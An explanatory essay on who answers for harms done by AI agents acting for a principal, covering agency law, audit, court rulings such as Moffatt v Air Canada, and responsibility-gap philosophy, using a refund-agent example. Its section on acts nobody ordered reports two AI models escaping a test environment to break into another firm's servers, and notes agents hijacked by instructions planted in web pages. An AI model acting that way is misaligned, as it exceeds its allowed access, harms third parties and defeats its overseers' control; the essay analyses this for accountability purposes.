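# Who answers for what automated systems do on someone's behalf, and what the power to audit changes

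## Delegation, responsibility and audit: the basic ideas

In delegation, one party, the principal, gives another, the delegate, authority to act on the principal's behalf. A homeowner delegates to an estate agent, and a company delegates to its employees. People and firms now also delegate to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or making payments. When a delegate does harm, the questions are who is to blame, who owes an explanation and who must pay. The answers depend partly on what people can find out about the delegate's conduct, and therefore on the power to audit, which is the power to examine evidence of what the delegate did. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and engineers have all worked on these questions, often using the same words for different things.

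### Delegates and tools

The law has the oldest detailed account of delegation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent may do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated, and has a duty to go no further. The range of permitted acts is the agent's scope of authority.

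Only people and organisations can be agents in this legal sense. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook that a machine or program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) agree that AI agents remain software, but still find agency law useful as a list of harms that a well-built system should avoid. Whatever its legal status, an AI agent is a delegate in the everyday sense.

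A delegate, unlike a tool, makes some of the decisions itself. Someone who types a payment into a banking app picks the payee and the amount, and the app carries out the instruction. Someone who asks an AI agent to pay whatever bills are due leaves it to decide which bills to pay, how much and when. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegations, attributes the difference to the vague, ordinary-language requests that agents work from, which give them more discretion over the task and more room to depart from what the user expected. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points to the use of machine learning in building these systems. Machine learning lets a system reach a goal without complete instructions for reaching it, so even its makers are less sure what it will do than they would be with ordinary software.

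The line between using a tool and delegating to an agent is not sharp. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats a routine call to a software subroutine as too limited to count as delegation, and places agents free to pursue any sub-goal without asking permission at the other extreme. In between, the principal can set limits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times, after which its authority lapses. The paper distinguishes this grant of authority from ownership, its term for the link between the agent and the human responsible for it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that use a person's online accounts, adds that the user must be able to withdraw the authority and that the agent can never do more with the account than the user could. On this view, the user also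 remains the contracting party.

An agent may pass part of its task to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third, forming a delegation chain. The first principal may have no contract with the last agent and no way to see what it does.

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent decide 100,000 refund claims a month. The agent wrongly denies 0.2% of them, or 200 claims, and each wrong denial costs the customer $500. Customers lose $100,000 a month, or $1 for every claim the agent decides. The shop is the principal and also the deployer, the party that puts the system to work. The company that makes or supplies the system is the provider. The customers are third parties, who are outside the delegation but bear the cost of its mistakes.

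### Five senses of "responsible"

Asking who is responsible for the 200 denials combines several questions. Most of the literature starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and Porter and colleagues adapt his list to AI. Five senses matter for delegation.

**Causing a harm.** A child barges into a visitor walking down a hall, and he stumbles into a Ming vase and breaks it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on the philosophy of criminal law, uses this case to show that a person can help cause a harm without doing anything wrong. Porter and colleagues recommend a correspondingly undemanding test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Most events have many causes in this sense.

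**Having a duty.** A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers in the pool, even on days when nobody gets into trouble. Such duties come with a role and exist before any harm occurs. Porter and colleagues add that whoever assigns such a duty should make it clear and achievable. Their counterexample is a driver expected to take over instantly from a self-driving car.

**Deserving blame.** A driver who hits a parked car because he was not paying attention is at fault and deserves moral criticism. Philosophers commonly require that the person had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what his conduct might cause. The visitor in the hall does not meet the control requirement. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another.

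**Being answerable.** *Legal and Moral Responsibility* concludes that moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that people must answer even for harm they caused by innocent accident. In its example, a driver hits a parked car and admits it to the owner. The owner does not yet know whether the driver was at fault, but can already demand an explanation, and could rightly criticise a driver who shrugged and walked off. If the driver swerved to miss a boy who had run into the road, that explanation averts blame, but the driver still owed it to the owner.

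**Being liable.** A delivery driver negligently injures a pedestrian while at work, and the driver's employer has to pay, although the employer did nothing wrong. Liability is the legal obligation to pay or be penalised, and it can exist with or without fault. Lawyers call the employer's version vicarious liability: one party is liable for another's wrong because of the relation between them. (*Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses "liability" more broadly, so that it includes being open to moral blame.)

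The senses are connected, but more loosely than people tend to assume. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for either blame or ordinary negligence liability. Confusing causation with blame has practical consequences. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which the English health service tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because people associate it so strongly with blame.

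In the shop, the agent's decision and the shop's decision to deploy the agent are both causes of each wrong denial. The shop owes the customer an explanation even if nobody there was careless. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what people at the shop or the provider controlled and could have foreseen. There may be nobody who meets these conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The law and the terms of sale determine who must pay the $500.

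An AI agent can fill very few of these places itself. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have duties, deserve blame or be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. This conflicts with a common description of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, define delegation to both humans and AI as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability. That definition works between humans, since an employee who accepts a task also accepts duties. Applied to software, it would leave responsibility with something that can neither apologise nor pay, and Porter and colleagues warn that firms could use such talk to escape their own duties. The temptation to hold software responsible is old, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*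 says that "blaming a computer is just plausible enough to tempt us". It is safer to say that a principal can give an AI agent a task and the authority to carry it out, while any duties stay with people and organisations.

The same entry reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum advises keeping accountability separate from liability to compensate. Compensation is concerned with the victim, whereas accountability requires examining what everyone involved did. If the shop pays $500 to a customer who complains, it has met its liability to that customer, but it has not found out why the agent denied the claim, and the customers who never complained have still not been compensated.

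### Auditability, audit and monitoring

Writers use "accountability" in different senses. Porter and colleagues use it to mean deserving blame. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to determine whether a system complied with the rules and to assign responsibility if it did not. The paper starts from an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The firm needs to know what happened, whether that broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that in most current deployments nobody could answer these questions with confidence.

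A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct and judge what it did. This evidence, called the audit record, has to cover what the delegate did, in what context and on whose authority. An audit is the examination of that evidence. Auditability can be good when the audit is poor or missing, and the reverse is also possible. The shop might keep flawless records that nobody opens, or an auditor might spend weeks on records too thin to show why the agent denied a claim. "I can check" is a statement about auditability, so it is true of the shop even if nobody opens its records.

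Live monitoring means watching the work as it happens. A dashboard that shows a sudden jump in denials lets the shop's staff pause the agent within minutes, which is faster than any audit would allow. But it does not show whether a particular customer was entitled to a refund. Nian and colleagues make the same complaint about the tracing software that developers use, which shows an operator that something happened but may lack the data needed to judge it, such as who approved the step. Usage of the term also varies. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish checking the final result from continuously tracking the process, but count both as monitoring. An accountant would call the first an audit.

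Review can also come before or after an act takes effect, and government auditors have long done both. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (2019), the current edition of principles that the international body of national audit offices adopted in 1977, distinguishes pre-audit from post-audit. Pre-audit can prevent damage, but it creates too much work and blurs responsibilities. Post-audit shows clearly who was responsible, may lead to compensation, and may prevent a recurrence, though it comes too late to prevent the first harm.

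Pre-audit would have both disadvantages in the shop. An employee who had to approve every denial before it was sent could in principle catch all 200 mistakes, but would also have to read every correct denial. And if the employee missed a mistake, they would have approved it, so the shop could blame the employee and the employee could blame the agent. Reviewing denials afterwards makes it clearer who is responsible, but leaves some customers waiting for money they should already have had.

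How much that delay matters depends on whether the act is reversible. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter controls on acts that nobody can undo, such as executing a trade or deleting a database. A wrongly denied refund is reversible because the shop can still pay it, provided someone discovers the mistake. Reviewing acts beforehand doesn't remove the need for records. Nian and colleagues point out that acts that pass the check still need a trace and blocked acts still need an explanation.

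The Lima Declaration also separates the power to audit from responsibility for what is audited. National audit offices have access to all records of a government's financial management, but the government remains "fully and solely responsible" for what it does or fails to do. It cannot excuse itself by pointing to the auditors' findings, unless those findings have the force of a legal judgment. Being able to examine the accounts does not make the auditors liable for misspent money.

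### From "I can check" to "I will answer for it"

A principal that can audit its delegate differs from an outside auditor because it also chose the delegate and can dismiss it. Desai and Riedl mention the head of a company who used AI tools to set up a sales site, write advertisements and deal with customers. When the software misquoted prices, he honoured the quotes, and he kept testing the software to prevent further errors. He might have honoured the quotes to keep his customers' goodwill, or because he had offered those prices. Either reason would have held even if he had been unable to test the software, so the example does not show that being able to check a delegate's work is itself a reason to accept responsibility for it.

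If someone can check what an automated system did, does that give them a reason to say "I will answer for it"? Saying this can mean promising to explain, accepting blame or agreeing to pay, and a reason for one may not be a reason for another. The idea behind the question consists of four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Audit supplies knowledge.** With a good record, someone can establish what the delegate did and whether it broke a rule. This is largely an engineering claim. Nian and colleagues defend one half of it when they argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That makes records necessary. Whether they are sufficient is less clear, since the formal account in *Auditable Agents* covers only rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement of prior approval, and a shop may want to know whether a denial was unfair.

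- **Audit makes blame fair.** If blame requires knowledge, a principal with the means of knowing looks like a better candidate for it. Timing is the difficulty. An audit in March of February's denials tells the shop something it may have had no way of knowing in February. If the shop changes nothing, the case for blaming it over April's denials is much stronger.

- **Audit makes liability efficient.** Economists ask which rule keeps the combined cost of harm and prevention lowest. Making the shop pay for wrong denials might give it a reason to use its records and correct the agent. The sums limit how far this goes: customers lose $100,000 a month, so if that is the only harm, a programme of checks that costs more than $100,000 a month wastes money even if it catches every mistake.

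- **The law attaches liability to the power to audit.** This is a claim about what statutes and courts actually do, and it could be false even if the other three were true. Control certainly matters in law. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, defines an agent as someone subject to another's "control or right to control the manner and means" of the work. A right to read the records afterwards may fall well short of that.

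## Deciding whether the act counts as the principal's

We have to decide whether the refund agent's decision counts as the shop's before we can ask whether the shop was careless. Lawyers call this first step attribution. A human delegate's act can count as the principal's if the principal authorised it, led other people to think it was authorised, or adopted it afterwards, or if the delegate did it in the course of work the principal had assigned. Any one of these is enough. Authority and adoption matter mostly for contracts, and the course of the work matters mostly for injuries.

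### Authority, actual and apparent

Suppose the shop still used people, and its manager told an employee named Dana to handle refund claims. Dana has express authority to approve and refuse claims, because the manager said so. Dana also has implied authority to do what the job requires, such as looking up orders and writing to customers. Both are forms of actual authority, which depends on what the principal has communicated to the delegate.

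A principal who reads the record and doesn't object can also widen the delegate's authority. If the manager reads Dana's files every week, sees refunds going to customers who missed the deadline by a day, and never objects, Dana may reasonably conclude that the shop allows such refunds.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the delegate has authority, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Suppose the manager privately tells Dana to pass on every claim above $300, but Dana forgets and promises a customer $500. Dana had no actual authority to do that, but the promise still binds the shop because the shop put Dana behind the refund counter and the customer had no way of knowing about the limit.

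A delegate cannot create apparent authority alone. If a stranger in the car park claims to work for the shop and promises refunds, the shop owes nothing, because it did nothing to encourage the belief that he worked there. If the shop replaces Dana with an AI agent on its website, a $300 limit hidden in the agent's instructions should protect the shop no better than the manager's private instruction to Dana did. A customer who feeds the agent trick messages until it promises $50,000 for a $500 coat is in a much weaker position, because the customer knows the shop never meant to offer that.

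### Ratification

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it gives the act the same effect as prior authorisation. The principal may ratify expressly, or by conduct that implies consent, such as keeping the money from an unauthorised sale. The principal must accept the whole transaction, so the shop cannot keep the price and refuse to honour the guarantee that Dana gave to get it.

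The power to audit affects attribution because a principal who reads the record learns facts that can make a ratification binding. Under the Restatement, a ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them. Suppose Dana has been selling extended warranties without permission, a review in March reveals it, and the shop keeps the fees. The shop will then have trouble arguing that the sales were Dana's alone. Not reading the record is a poor defence, though, because a shop that knows it has not looked and keeps the fees anyway may have accepted the risk of whatever the record contains.

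### Wrongs done in the course of the work

For an employer to be vicariously liable, the employee must have committed the wrong in the course of employment, but the employer need not have authorised it. If liability depended on authority alone, employers would hardly ever pay for accidents, such as a delivery driver hitting a pedestrian.

The classic statement of the limit comes from *Joel v Morison*, an English case of 1834 about a servant whose cart knocked down a pedestrian. Baron Parke told the jury that a master must pay if the servant was on the master's business, even if he had gone out of his way against orders, but not if he had gone off on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian, so the master had to pay.

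An employee who takes a forbidden route to a customer's house is still going there for the employer. Under the Restatement's modern version of this idea, an employee leaves the scope of employment by pursuing an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

These rules cover employees. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a removal firm, is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence, because the contractor runs its own business and controls how it works. A shop that rents an AI agent can sensibly compare this to hiring a contractor only if the contractor is the agent's provider, because an injured passer-by can sue a removal firm but not a program. And the provider may not know which claim the agent is deciding.

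### How the law attributes what software does

All these tests assume a delegate who can consent, hold beliefs and have purposes. The law does not recognise these capacities in a program, so software cannot be a legal agent. Courts and legislatures have mostly avoided the difficulty by treating the software's actions as the user's own.

**Contracts.** *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, explains that every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The term is unfortunate, since the official comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. Under Section 14, as enacted in Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*), two programs can form a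 contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and a program and a person can also form one. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

So the contract binds the program's user whether or not anybody checked. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, under which a customer generally cannot hold a seller to an obvious pricing error, and it does not cover injuries.

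**A chatbot's advice.** Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot when booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy was different, and it refused to pay. In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) reproduces the passage in which the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website.

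Attributing the chatbot's statement to Air Canada did not by itself decide the case. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement made negligently, and a loss from relying on it, according to the law firm Lerners. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is a useful model because the tribunal first attributed the statement to the airline and then asked separately whether the airline had been careless.

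**AI summaries.** On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich attributed the words of Google's AI to the company without making any finding of fault (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned the summaries that the AI writes above Google's search results. Google's search box suggested adding the word for "scam" to a publisher's name. The summary that followed began with "yes" and linked the publisher to disreputable firms. None of the web pages it cited made that link.

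German courts had long required search engines to act only after notice of an obvious violation on someone else's page. The Munich judges refused to extend this rule to the summary, which they held to be Google's own statement. The summary had its own wording and structure, and it contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had also chosen to offer the AI and was the only party able to influence its algorithms. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The order is preliminary, and Google can appeal it, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

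Google argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves. LG München I answered that speakers do not normally escape liability just because further research could disprove what they said. The Canadian tribunal had similarly not expected customers to check one part of an airline's website against another. Google's own ability to check, however, counted against the company. It could compare the summary with the sources without contacting anybody, and this was one of the Munich court's reasons for treating the summary differently from a list of links.

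Courts may still attribute the same feature's output differently under another legal rule. Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume maker's trademark claim over AI summaries that pointed users to cheaper imitations. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the two rulings. The Berlin summaries largely repeated the ordinary search results, with a link for each statement, and the court thought users would not see them as Google advertising its own goods. Google had displayed the trademarks without using them as its own.

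**The "it acted by itself" defence.** California has taken a narrower step. Its *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section came from a bill, AB 316, and the Assembly approved the final text by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It removes a defence but doesn't itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to somebody else's fault. The shop could not argue that the agent decided alone, but it could present evidence that the provider had changed the model overnight without telling anyone.

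Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took the idea of AI as a tool further at a conference in September 2026. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, quotes him as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. Ferguson also said that in many cases where companies had reported agents breaking loose, the audit trails showed that the agents had followed instructions. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, points out that these were conference remarks, not a rule.

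Unlike a hammer, an automated delegate chooses many of the steps itself. The principal may therefore have instructed it to do the task but not to take the step that did the harm. Comparing the delegate to a hammer also favours toolmakers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that Ferguson had earlier opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he thought it wrong to penalise a developer for what others might do with its product. On that view, the shop would be responsible for a wrong denial, but the provider might not be.

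### When nobody ordered the act

Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. If nobody at OpenAI asked for this, the company has a good defence under the tests of authority. A reasonable contractor would not take an instruction to complete a test as permission to break into another firm's computers. Hugging Face did not let the models in because it thought they spoke for OpenAI, so there was no apparent authority either. And OpenAI disclosed the break-in as a security incident, which hardly amounts to adopting it.

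The course-of-employment test is less favourable to OpenAI. Under Parke's rule, a servant who went out of his way against orders could still make his master liable if he was on the master's business. The models were in a test that OpenAI was running and had no private errand to pursue. This suggests that an AI agent is never on a frolic of its own, even when it disobeys.

Training can leave a model with tendencies that its developer neither wanted nor knew about, and an agent acting on one of them may serve no purpose of the principal's. An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page that it reads. The hijacked agent is then serving the outsider's purposes, and the principal's best argument is that the outsider should be treated as the wrongdoer.

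When a model acts on an unwanted tendency, the reason for the frolic exception is a better guide than its wording. The exception exists because employees have lives of their own, which the employer does not direct and should not have to insure. A model under test has no such life. Its developer trained it, started it and decided where to run it, so even behaviour that served nobody's purpose resulted from the developer's work. This is a good reason to attribute the break-in to OpenAI. It is a weaker reason to attribute a similar act to a shop that only rents the model, even though the shop chose to use it.

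Another obstacle is technical. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, and a program cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense. A claimant must either persuade a court to extend the rule by analogy or identify a wrong that the company itself committed. A public interest law group that sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 appears to be doing both. It argues for attribution when it claims that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If it can prove that, it may hardly need to attribute the break-in to OpenAI, because letting the agents run was OpenAI's own act. OpenAI calls the suit meritless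 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, want investigators to concentrate on the company's own acts. They warn that investigators who study the model's behaviour but neglect the design of its environment and the decisions of managers risk building the company's defence for it. Ferguson's approach has this weakness too. An investigator who searches the audit trail for an order to break in and finds none might clear the company, even though the real failure was that nobody had secured the test.

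Attributing an act to a principal does not establish that anyone intended it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that US hacking laws are badly equipped for AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan attributes the difficulty to the main federal statute, which requires a person to gain access intentionally. A court could treat the break-in as OpenAI's act and still find that no person there intended it. The Munich judges made a similar distinction. They treated the summary as Google's statement but gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the summary came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction.

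### Does agency law fit AI agents at all?

Agency law developed around people, and AI agents differ from employees in important ways. An employee normally takes orders from one employer, whereas the provider's training, the shop's instructions and the customer's messages all influence what a refund agent does, so it can seem arbitrary to pick one of these parties as the principal. Employees also owe their employer loyalty, and the employer has remedies against those who betray it. Software has no such duties, and a provider could even design it to favour the provider. Finally, a driver has a reason to watch the road because he may lose his job and have to pay damages himself if he is careless, but the prospect of a lawsuit does not deter a program.

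Most of this does not affect attribution. A dishonest clerk who pockets a customer's payment can still bind the shop that put him in that job. The clerk's duties of loyalty protect the shop, and the customer's rights do not depend on whether the clerk kept them. The law also does not need to find a single principal. The contract of sale names the shop, but a court can hold a provider responsible for the same event on other grounds, and AB 316 applies to both developers and users.

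The deterrence argument is stronger. A human driver and the driver's employer both have a reason to prevent accidents, whereas only the people and firms around an AI agent can take precautions. This difference is serious, but it is a stronger reason to hold those firms responsible for the agent's acts.

The rulings on Air Canada and Google show that a court can attribute software's output to a principal without treating the software as a person. This may be harsher on principals than agency law, because an employer can argue that an employee's act fell outside the scope of their authority, but part of a website has no such scope. If Moffatt had spoken to a human clerk, Air Canada could have argued about what the clerk was allowed to promise, although apparent authority might well have defeated that argument. When the software is treated as a tool, limits on the principal's responsibility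 have to come from elsewhere, such as whether the customer's reliance was reasonable or the harm foreseeable.

This approach still needs someone to attribute the act to. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) argues that corporate liability can work in OpenAI's case but does not cover AI agents that have no owner. If someone released an agent anonymously and it kept itself running, a court could call it a tool and still have no one to hold liable. The shop's refund agent, by contrast, has an obvious owner, or at least an obvious user.

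### One wrongly denied refund

A customer returns a faulty $500 camera within the shop's return period. The shop's AI agent misreads the delivery date and refuses the refund.

The agent had authority to refuse this claim, even though the claim was valid, because the shop had left it to the agent to judge which claims were valid. A mistaken judgment about a date is still the kind of judgment the shop delegated. The shop might argue that it had authorised the agent to refuse only invalid claims, but then a delegate would lose its authority whenever it made a mistake. The shop would have a stronger argument if the agent had refused every customer called Smith, since no reasonable delegate could have thought the shop wanted this. Even then, the refusal would have come through the shop's website, under the shop's name, and in the course of the work the shop had assigned. If an employee later reads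 the file, notices the wrong date and deliberately lets the refusal stand, the shop has probably ratified it as well.

The customer may not need any of these tests to recover the $500. The shop owed the refund under the contract of sale, and it breaks that contract by failing to pay, whoever or whatever made the decision. Attribution matters more when the agent does more than refuse. Suppose it also tells the customer that the camera has no manufacturer's warranty, and the customer believes this and lets the warranty expire. That loss comes from a false statement, as Moffatt's did, and the customer would have to show that the statement counts as the shop's and, in a negligence claim, that the shop was careless. If the agent instead promises a refund to someone who is not entitled to one, the shop would be the one wanting to disown the promise, and apparent authority may prevent it from doing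 so.

The provider's position differs because it sold the customer nothing. Building the model does not by itself make the refusal the provider's act, so a customer who sued it would need another ground, such as a defect in the product or carelessness in making it.

The shop therefore owes refunds on all 200 wrong denials each month, even if nobody who works there did anything wrong.

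## Deciding whether anyone is to blame

Blame for the 200 wrong denials is harder to establish than the duty to refund them, because blame requires a fault. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether automated systems cause harms that are nobody's fault.

### Control and knowledge

Blame usually has two requirements, which philosophers call the control condition and the knowledge condition. A person has control if they could have acted differently in a way that would have affected the outcome. A driver who faints without warning fails the control condition, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle fails the knowledge condition.

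The knowledge condition also covers what a person should have known, so it gives people a reason to check. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. A driver who never has her car checked may know just as little about the wheel, but her ignorance is a poor excuse.

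### Matthias's argument

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn will do harm for which nobody meets these conditions. With an ordinary device, he says, the operating manual determines who is responsible. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Users have control over a device because they know from the manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, what it will do. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it works.

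His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust to blame people for events they could not sufficiently control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, because that depends partly on what it learns from people and situations the maker never sees.
3. The operator often cannot predict or correct it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
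4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
5. Some harms are therefore nobody's fault, although our sense of justice demands that someone answer for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so its maker had to allow it some errors. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

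He largely takes the fourth step for granted. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, gave a reason for it. As Kneer and Christen summarise his argument, only something that can be punished can be morally responsible, and a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

The second step fits the lift better than the refund agent. If the agent's model stays fixed between updates, the shop can test it on old claims before using it. At an error rate of 0.2%, a test on 10,000 claims should produce about 20 wrong denials. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that knowing 97% of lifts perform close to their best is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. But people can deserve blame for a harm without knowing who will suffer it. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street can't predict which pedestrian he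 will hit, but that doesn't excuse him. Nor does the shop's inability to predict which customers will lose money excuse it, if the risk was unreasonable.

### Four gaps, and what a record can do about them

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that systems that do not learn can also cause them. A good record would help with some gaps more than others.

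| Gap | What is missing | What a good record could do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Show who knew what and when, but not give anyone foresight they lacked |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI | Show what information the system used, though perhaps not why it reached its conclusion |
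| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from a public body | The same, provided that citizens or someone acting for them can see the record |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm among those who design and use the system | Little, unless someone reads it regularly and has to act on it |

The public accountability gap doesn't arise for the shop, but it would for a welfare office. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not say why the systems they supplied to some US states had made mistakes about benefits. A detailed record in a contractor's files would not have helped a claimant who had no access to it.

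In deciding culpability, it matters whether no one is at fault or people merely cannot tell who is. If the record shows that a manager told the agent to refuse more claims the day before the denials began, then someone was at fault all along and only the evidence was missing. If it shows that everyone took reasonable care, it confirms that there is a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, similarly reject the idea that making a system transparent and tracing every causal link would solve the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a few experts may understand a complex system's behaviour only "after the fact", which does not mean that anybody could have predicted it.

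### Tracing the fault to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash by the time it happens, but he had control when he started drinking. Philosophers call this tracing, because it looks for the fault in an earlier decision, made when the person still met both conditions. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the corresponding reply to Matthias the most obvious one and attribute it to Himmelreich and Johnson. The reply is that even if nobody could have predicted a particular harm, somebody chose to use a machine they knew was unpredictable.

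Blame can be traced to an earlier decision only if that decision was faulty. Suppose the shop's human clerks wrongly denied 1,000 claims a month, and the shop replaced them with an agent that wrongly denies 200. It is hard to call that decision careless, even though the shop knew the agent would sometimes be wrong. Vallor and Vierkant report a similar response from the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who thinks that refusing to use such systems would sacrifice too much as they become safer and more useful.

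The shop might still be at fault for something more specific, such as launching the agent without giving customers a way to appeal. It therefore makes sense to look for a precaution somebody left out, rather than assume that using the agent was itself the fault.

Sometimes there will be no such precaution. The philosophers Simpson and Müller accept this. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates having no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable care with AI. If engineers set the standard, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame for an accident when other well-informed people would disagree.

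### Tools, dogs and accidents

Köhler (2020) argues in *Instrumental Robots* that we already know how to judge people who use something partly independent as an instrument, because we judge people who use animals this way. Someone who sells an attack dog to the police must train it properly and warn the buyer of the risks. The officer who handles it must keep it from harming bystanders. If either fails in these duties and the dog bites someone, whoever failed is responsible, even though nobody could have predicted the bite. Köhler thinks designers and users of AI have the same kinds of duty, and that sending out an armed robot whose conduct nobody can predict is reckless.

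Köhler calls a harm an accident if everybody took due care and the risk was low, and says it is proper to think that no one is responsible for it. He and Matthias therefore agree that some harms are nobody's fault, but they disagree about whether anything is missing when no one is responsible. It is easy to side with Köhler about a $500 refund, because the shop pays the money, apologises, and corrects the agent. It is harder in Sparrow's example, where an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. "Accident" seems the wrong word for that, even if every human involved took due care.

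Köhler also says that users have much more control over AI than over animals and should meet stricter standards. This is doubtful for a shop that rents its agent. The shop can write instructions and limit how much the agent spends, but it may be unable to inspect the model or stop the provider from changing it, whereas a police handler works with the same dog from day to day.

### Is the problem new?

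Some philosophers deny that AI creates any special responsibility gap. According to Vallor and Vierkant, Tigard points out that we already hold people accountable for dogs that bite, and that we demand reasons from people even though they often don't know why they acted. Vallor and Vierkant go further and call the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility "a red herring" in debates about AI. Psychological research suggests that hidden biases, tiredness and hunger influence people's choices without their noticing. If imperfect knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, people would rarely be responsible for anything.

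This is a good argument against demanding perfect knowledge or complete control. But we still need the conditions. We excuse the nurse with the mislabelled bottle because she could not have known the label was wrong.

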